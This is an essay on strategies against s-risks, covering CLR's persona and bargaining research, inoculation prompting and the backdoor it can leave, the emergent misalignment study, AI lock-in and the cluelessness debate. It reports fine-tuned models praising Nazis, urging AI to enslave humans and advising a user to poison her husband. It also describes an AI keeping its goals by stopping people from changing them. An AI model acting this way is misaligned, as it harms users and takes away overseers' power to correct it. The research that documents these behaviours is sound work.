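According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the organisation began drafting policies in 2025 to make advanced AI systems more likely to use bargaining methods called safe Pareto improvements. It planned to turn these policies into practical requests to AI companies in 2026. The research agenda also includes tests to identify models that endorse rash commitments or reason badly about these methods.

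The experimental work of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concerns AI personas, the clusters of character traits that language models can display. The traits of most concern are spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. According to CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, its researchers used to concentrate on measuring such traits, particularly those that could make conflicts worse. They now put more effort into understanding and steering how the traits emerge, and also consider AI systems that might want to create suffering outside any conflict. One unpublished project examined whether models become spiteful after training on zero-sum games. CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces the risk of extinction as well as s-risks.

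A third line of research is about when it is safe to intervene. For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to look for ways its own work on personas and bargaining could backfire, and for developments that would show the time was right to act. CLR therefore doesn't treat the narrowness of its projects as enough to make them safe. It had a fundraising target of $400,000 and hoped to hire one researcher for this work.

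One of its techniques, inoculation prompting, shows why. Researchers add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to a model's training examples, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In an illustrative experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Later work listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk found that giving every example the same instruction leaves a backdoor, through which similar instructions still bring out the unwanted trait. Researchers then found that using varied instructions on a small set of safe examples greatly reduces the problem. They could find and reduce the side effect within a year or so because they could test the technique on real models, whereas nobody can test a campaign to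 change a society's values in this way.

### Emergent misalignment

Work on personas grew partly out of an unexpected finding in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers from CLR, on what happens when a language model learns one narrow bad behavior. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they found the effect. The team, based at the nonprofit Truthful AI, was studying models' self-knowledge. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw, with no mention that the code was unsafe.

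The models wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked the retrained GPT-4o to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they started asking it questions unrelated to programming. In some answers it praised the Nazis or called for AI to enslave humans, and it told a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

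A control experiment suggests that insecure code alone does not cause the change. When the researchers changed the requests so that users wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become broadly misaligned, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the paper. A later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, put the rate of misaligned answers as high as 50% in some cases. Other groups produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and even on a liking for unpopular art. OpenAI's researchers think that models learn many personas in their initial training and that narrow bad examples strengthen a toxic one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect holds across model families and sizes, but that its cause is still disputed and the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

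Betley told Quanta Magazine that the result was "a totally accidental finding", and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* also reports that it surprised the team.

None of these researchers presents the result as evidence about unknown s-risks, but it bears on how people might discover them. It supports Baumann's view that important pathways are still missing from the list, since few people would have named careless code as a source of malicious behaviour in AI. But only the route was new, because DiGiovanni's guide had already warned that training might accidentally produce AI systems that want to cause harm. Someone working on malevolent AI in general would have been preparing for the right type of danger without knowing about this version.

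The discovery also supports targeted research. Researchers found the effect by experimenting on real models, and within months others had developed ways to reduce it. Promoting compassion or reforming elections would not have revealed it. But the researchers weren't looking for the effect, so finding it is better evidence for exploratory experiments on AI than for trying to block a pathway chosen in advance. Such experiments can reveal surprises only in technology that already exists.

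The evidence about s-risks is much weaker. The models produced hostile text, often inconsistently, and the experiments provide no evidence about suffering. An s-risk of this kind would also require an AI with lasting malicious aims and enormous power.

### Timing and lock-in

Targeted AI work looks most attractive if AI will soon cause a lock-in. DiGiovanni argues that an AI with definite goals would generally try to preserve them, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. If one system could defeat its rivals and stop people from altering its goals, those goals might shape the future for a very long time. Anyone trying to influence the long-term future would then need to predict the effects of their work only up to the lock-in. Early AI work might also reduce s-risks from technologies that nobody has thought of yet, because the same AI would later decide how to use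 them.

Values and institutions usually change too slowly to influence a lock-in that comes soon. DiGiovanni considers institutional reform particularly useful if lock-in is unlikely soon or if nobody can prevent it. Suppose a moral movement would need thirty years to influence the people who control powerful technology. If there is an even chance that lock-in will come sooner, the movement's expected benefit falls by about half. Baumann's argument about timing implies that an approaching lock-in makes advocacy more urgent, but this holds only if the advocacy can work before lock-in happens.

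How soon a lock-in could happen depends partly on how fast AI progresses. In the survey of researchers that DiGiovanni cited in 2023, the median estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2059. Median dates in later expert surveys have been earlier. Even if 2059 were right, a movement that started in 2026 and needed thirty years would finish only three years before then.

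But fast progress alone does not produce a lock-in. Power could remain divided among many AI systems and governments, or people could keep the ability to change the systems' goals. Earlier forecast dates for powerful AI weaken the case for waiting to work on it, but they do not show that the first powerful systems will fix humanity's values permanently. Baumann's doubt about whether AI is an exceptionally important way to influence the future may therefore still be justified.

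Targeted work also has deadlines. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so they may come too late if AI systems start making binding commitments before researchers have solved the remaining problems. CLR hopes AI assistants will eventually take over some of this research, but when DiGiovanni published the agenda in 2026, models were still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

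## Whether anyone can know that broad work helps

Baumann argues that because most s-risks are unforeseen, people should work on conditions that matter however the suffering comes about. DiGiovanni agrees that most s-risks are unforeseen but doesn't think the advice follows. People who haven't thought of most of the ways the future could go wrong also haven't thought of most of the ways their work could affect it. Compassion or better institutions might prevent an unforeseen disaster or help cause one. The same is true of targeted work, so DiGiovanni concludes that people who care equally about everyone affected, however distant, have no good reason to think any strategy will do more good overall than another, or than doing nothing.

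DiGiovanni made this argument in a series of essays in 2025. *Cluelessness*, his June 2026 summary, reduces it to three premises. The first is that, to prefer one action to another for its overall consequences, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities). The second is that people whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse have no such reason. The third is that everyone's understanding is that coarse when the consequences extend across the whole future. The argument doesn't rule out other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

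### Unawareness and the catch-all

A gambler who rolls a die is uncertain which number will come up, but knows all six possible results and what each would pay. Someone who is unaware has not thought of some of the possible results. DiGiovanni also counts people as unaware of results they can describe only in outline. For example, "a hostile AI takes over" covers futures with enormously different amounts of suffering, so nobody can say precisely how bad it would be. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that unawareness is just more missing information, and that people make trade-offs with missing information all the time. DiGiovanni answers that people can only make trade-offs between outcomes they can specify.

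One way to account for possibilities one has missed is to group them into a single catch-all hypothesis and give it a probability, much as Ord did for unforeseen human-made risks. Choosing between strategies also requires estimating how much good or harm each would do if something in the catch-all came true, which is much harder than estimating the probability.

The ideas people have had are a poor guide to the ones they have missed, because they are not a random sample. People tend to think of what interests them, what their friends discuss and what the founders of their movement happened to write about. This could make a strategy look better or worse than it is. Suppose an advocate for digital minds learns of a new objection to the work. It might be the last important one, or a sign that there are many more. To tell which, the advocate would need to know how likely people were to come across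 that objection in either case. This is a particular worry for s-risks, because the known scenarios were written down by so few people.

### The decision rule

DiGiovanni therefore represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. Under the maximality rule, one strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had earlier drawn similarly sceptical conclusions from this rule in *Maximal Cluelessness*.

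An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that advocacy for digital minds is worth +10 if it prevents people from neglecting them, and −8 if it helps a hostile AI gain power by winning human sympathy. Doing nothing is worth 0. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected value of advocacy is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = +6.4.

With the weights reversed, it is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4.

If both weightings are reasonable, the rule cannot rank advocacy against doing nothing. Averaging the two results would give +1, but DiGiovanni would ask why the two weightings should count equally.

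The rule can sometimes rank options despite disagreement about the weights. Advocacy is as good as doing nothing when the good outcome has a weight of 4/9, or about 0.44. If every reasonable weight for that outcome lay between 0.5 and 0.8, advocacy would be worth between +1 and +6.4, so it would be better than doing nothing. The rule can also rank two strategies whose ranges of value overlap. If careful advocacy were worth one point more than careless advocacy under every weighting, the rule would favor it, even if neither could be ranked against doing nothing.

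The catch-all makes such results harder to get. Suppose everyone agrees on the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the known outcomes, but there is an even chance that the actual outcome is an unforeseen one instead. Advocacy is then better than nothing only if its average effect in the unforeseen cases is above −6.4. It may well be, but that claim needs an argument, and a list of known scenarios doesn't provide one.

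### Two tests for an intervention

DiGiovanni tests any intervention by asking whether the outcome it aims at is better, and whether the action brings about that outcome without side effects that matter more. An intervention can pass one test and fail the other.

The 2025 essays apply the first test to work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are harmful. In their example, this work makes permanent rule by a rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely. It makes rule by benevolent people 1 point more likely, rule by malevolent people 0.1 points more likely, and all other outcomes 0.9 points more likely. The rogue AI's future has a value of 0.7, the malevolent people's −0.2 and the other outcomes 0. If the benevolent people's future is worth 2, the work has an expected value of +0.0058. If that future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because its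 rulers think badly about ethics, the expected value is −0.0122. DiGiovanni describes the inputs as wild guesses, and the argument is that nobody has much better ones.

The second test matters more for s-risks. Suppose a project moves ten percentage points of probability from a future controlled by a rogue AI to one controlled by benevolent people, but also moves one point from the rogue AI future to one controlled by malevolent people. The project does harm overall if the malevolent future is worse than the rogue AI future by more than ten times as much as the benevolent future is better. That is quite possible for someone whose main concern is the worst outcomes.

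The same tests apply to Baumann's risk factors. Less hostility between great powers seems better, but peaceful powers might also settle space sooner and take animal farming with them. Even if less hostility is better, a programme still has to succeed in reducing it. DiGiovanni objects that, once we count all of a programme's effects, nobody can say why its chance of doing good should be 60% rather than 40%.

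### Whether unknown effects cancel out

DiGiovanni says that MacAskill and Nate Soares have both suggested that, since nobody knows whether the unforeseen effects are good or bad on balance, people should treat the good and bad ones as cancelling out and decide based on the known effects.

Assuming that unknown good and bad effects balance out is reasonable when the effects are plainly random, such as which strangers happen to meet because a campaign held a rally. It is much less convincing when people have reasons to expect both good and bad effects and cannot weigh them against each other. If an advocate assumes a perfect balance and then discovers that the work might help a hostile AI, the discovery suggests that they could have missed other effects too. To keep the assumption, they would have to believe that the effects still balance exactly after this discovery and after each later one.

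Any small bonus to one option breaks a real tie, but it may not settle the matter when the options can't be compared. If we add 0.1 to the value of digital-minds advocacy under every weighting, its range moves from between −4.4 and +6.4 to between −4.3 and +6.5, and the rule still cannot rank it against doing nothing. For the same reason, DiGiovanni rejects the suggestion that people should act on whatever weak evidence they have, as if it broke a tie.

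Baumann's case would gain little even if the effects of broad work on unforeseen pathways did cancel out, because it requires those effects to be good overall. People would then choose between broad and targeted work by their effects in the known scenarios, where targeted work is at its strongest.

### The altruist of 1800

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, offers historical evidence that broad work does help. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible and could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom were important. Promoting them may have been close to the best choice available then, so it may be a good choice now. Beckstead's comparison with 1500 mainly shows that designing telephones would have been premature, whereas Tomasik names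 broad goals and says that they worked.

DiGiovanni grants that this is some evidence, but considers it weak. For two centuries, human welfare on Earth depended mostly on economic and social forces acting on human biology, and peace helped for obvious reasons. The far future may depend on how superintelligent systems settle space, or on forces that nobody has identified. Whether the outcome counts as a success also depends on the goal. Someone in 1800 who wanted above all to save immortal souls would regard much of modern philosophy as a catastrophe.

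Even the historical success is open to dispute. Twentieth-century dictators also reflected on ambitious philosophical ideas, and stable, prosperous societies built factory farms. The second example is especially awkward for Baumann, who gives moral weight to animals. If farmed animals count fully, the altruist of 1800 might have helped to build a civilisation that caused more suffering than it prevented. Counting more kinds of victims can therefore make it unclear whether a broad intervention helps or harms overall. The example doesn't show that promoting reflection was a mistake, though, because reflection also produced the movement against factory farming.

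### Chess and changes of scale

In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (September 2022), Magnus Vinding of CRS argues more generally that people can find fairly robust ways of reducing suffering even when they can't predict outcomes. Chess players can't foresee how a game will go, but they know that losing pieces for no reason is usually bad. Politicians, athletes and engineers also have sound strategies for situations they can't predict in detail. To reduce suffering, Vinding suggests building up the movement, promoting concern for suffering and promoting cooperation.

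Vinding concedes that uncertainty grows when the aim is to help all sentient beings, but argues that a larger scale alone need not change the best strategy. By analogy, players of many video games would still benefit from gathering resources, learning more and strengthening their position if the map were much larger.

That is true of a larger map with the same rules. Chess players know what counts as winning, and millions of finished games have shown them which habits lead to it. People trying to prevent s-risks have no finished cases to learn from. Suppose a chess game switches, at some unknown move, to a variant in which the first player to lose every piece wins. A player who had carefully protected their pieces would then be behind, but a player who understood both games better than their opponent would still have an advantage.

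The analogy therefore holds better for knowledge than for resources or influence when the scale changes. It gives some support to research, less to building a larger movement, and very little to promoting any particular value. Vinding also makes a weaker claim, that people are at least less uncertain about strategies than about outcomes. That could be true even if they did not know which of two strategies is better.

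### Capacity building

Baumann's advice to put future people in a better position seems to avoid most of these problems. If people today have considered too few possibilities, they can leave the decision to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni's answer depends on how visible the work is.

Building a movement, spreading values and seeking influence over AI have large side effects. Warning about a danger can also draw attention to the technology behind it. "Influence for our values" covers many things, including money, political power, bargaining strength and access to advanced AI, and gaining one could mean losing another.

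Saving money, quietly getting to know like-minded people, and doing research but sharing it selectively have smaller side effects. Successors with more money and knowledge would presumably make better choices by their own standards. But people who save may miss an opportunity that soon disappears, and others may copy them. Research can lead later altruists to a project that turns out worse than what they would have done otherwise. If any of these side effects influences a lock-in, it could matter more than everything the savings or the research achieve.

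These examples are less persuasive than the earlier ones because they show that research could do harm, which nobody denies, but do not make harm seem as likely as benefit. In *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a discussion post from August 2026, a critic finds it hard to believe that people cannot justify even basic learning. DiGiovanni puts the burden of proof on those who claim that the benefit is larger. Baumann's position probably depends more on whether that is fair than on anything else in the dispute.

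### Replies from the essay competition

The Effective Altruism Forum held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) from 17 to 23 August, inviting essays against DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures, saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is not strong evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni wrote it and another judge had published a similar one.

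Several entrants asked when a best guess can be trusted and when it rests on too coarse a picture. Jim Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (17 August 2026) starts with a button that would certainly cause human extinction. People who think extinction is bad can surely prefer not to press it. The choices then become more realistic. Stopping an attack that would probably fail to kill everyone is less clearly good, because the survivors might have learned to prevent worse attacks. Persuading the United States government to take nuclear risks more seriously might also alarm Russia or take attention away from AI. Untargeted community building comes near the end of the list. Buhler shows that best guesses must stop being trustworthy somewhere after the button, but does not identify a real choice for which they can be trusted. Even if such choices exist, Baumann's work on values and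 communities would probably be among the last to qualify.

DiGiovanni draws the line where the verdict starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the details. This also answers *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an August 2026 post that compares the argument to radical scepticism. People who treat a headache understand roughly how the treatment works and have seen it succeed, so the details they leave out rarely change the verdict.

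Marc Moffett (17 August 2026) tries to show that some broad work can be expected to do more good than harm. Moffett's example is education, which makes further learning easier and helps people notice and correct mistakes. People also have selfish reasons to prevent disasters but no corresponding reason to prevent benefits, so the good effects of education should last longer than the bad. This argument is promising because it gives a reason why even unforeseen effects would tend to be good. It works poorly for s-risks, though, because the victims may be animals or digital minds, and the people with the power to help them may have no selfish reason to do so.

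Ben West, in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (17 August 2026), compares a newly discovered consideration to the result of a calculation one had not yet done. The facts were already there, and people might be able to estimate how much their conclusions would change with further thought. This comparison fits s-risk pathways that are merely unexplored, but not those that depend on future discoveries, because no amount of calculation would have told a medieval scholar about fission.

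Nicholaos Jones (11 August 2026) argues that DiGiovanni has given no good reason to think that impartiality requires comparing all possible consequences. Jones suspects that it doesn't, but does not try to prove it. A judge can be impartial by being competent, diligent and free from bias, without considering the whole future. This kind of impartiality may be enough to justify many charitable choices, but Baumann cannot rely on it, because his reason for broad work is that unforeseen and distant suffering matters.

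Vinding returned to the subject under a pseudonym and shared second prize. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (17 August 2026), Vinding attacks the rule itself. Suppose that the expected effect of an action ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group. The rule cannot say that acting is better than doing nothing, which is hard to accept. Vinding argues that one option can be better than another to some degree, and offers a simple measure for comparing an action with doing nothing when its range includes zero:

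(highest value + lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The result lies between −1 and 1. For digital-minds advocacy it is (6.4 − 4.4) / (6.4 + 4.4), or about 0.19, which slightly favours acting. But if the least favourable reasonable weight for the good outcome is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the lowest value falls to −7.1 and the measure to about −0.05, which slightly favours doing nothing. Clifton and DiGiovanni both made this kind of objection, that a measure based on the ends of a range gives little guidance if nobody can say where the range ends.

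Vinding's reply would preserve more of Baumann's conclusion than any of the others. It recommends research and flexible resources, on the grounds that much of their value comes from letting people act on considerations they have yet to discover. Unawareness would then be a reason to do this work. But someone who rejects the rule must still show that the benefits outweigh the side effects, and Vinding says that this part of the case needs further development. The argument also gives much less support to campaigns to change values or voting systems.

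Elliott Thornley won first prize with an essay of 17 August 2026 that works within the rule. Suppose one action saves 100 lives if some unknown claim is true, a second saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. The rule may not rank either of the first two above the third. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation whether the claim is true or false, so the rule ranks the coin toss above the third action. Thornley concludes that people can reject an action if no reasonable set of probabilities makes it the best one.

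Similar reasoning could favour a mixture of projects. Suppose that a second project gains 10 where digital-minds advocacy loses 8, and loses 8 where advocacy gains 10. If half the effort achieves half the effect, splitting effort equally between the two yields +1 either way, which beats doing nothing under every weighting of the two outcomes. This would support Baumann's preference for some broad and some targeted work if the two kinds of work failed in opposite circumstances. Nobody has shown that they do, and both might fail in the same unforeseen circumstances. Thornley's test also permits too many strategies to support broad work in particular, because a strategy can be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another. According to Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton gave this as a reason not to let the test override other moral views.

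### Setting aside effects that nobody can assess

Bracketing means basing a choice only on the effects one can assess. A donation for malaria nets saves lives soon and may change the distant future in ways nobody can judge. Someone who brackets the distant effects still has a reason to donate. Bracketing does not assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

The result depends on how people divide up the effects. An entrant writing as "Impartial Partially", who shared second prize for an essay of 17 August 2026, divides them by individual. Each person affected gives a verdict on the choice, and only the verdicts that one can work out count. DiGiovanni found this approach well motivated but doubted that it would give much guidance, since a donation is also good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Mogensen objected that the verdicts seem to depend on how one picks out the individuals,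 for example by who they are or by the outcome they would have under one of the options.

If bracketing works, DiGiovanni thinks it arguably favours near-term causes. Bracketing would then remove unknown s-risks from the decision, along with Baumann's special reason for broad work. Leaving unforeseen possibilities out as a practical matter, an attitude Toby Crisford examines in *A case for ignoring unawareness* (17 August 2026), has the same effect. Some broad work would still be worth doing for its near-term benefits, such as less cruelty to animals or calmer politics, but it would have to compete on those benefits with malaria nets and better conditions on farms.
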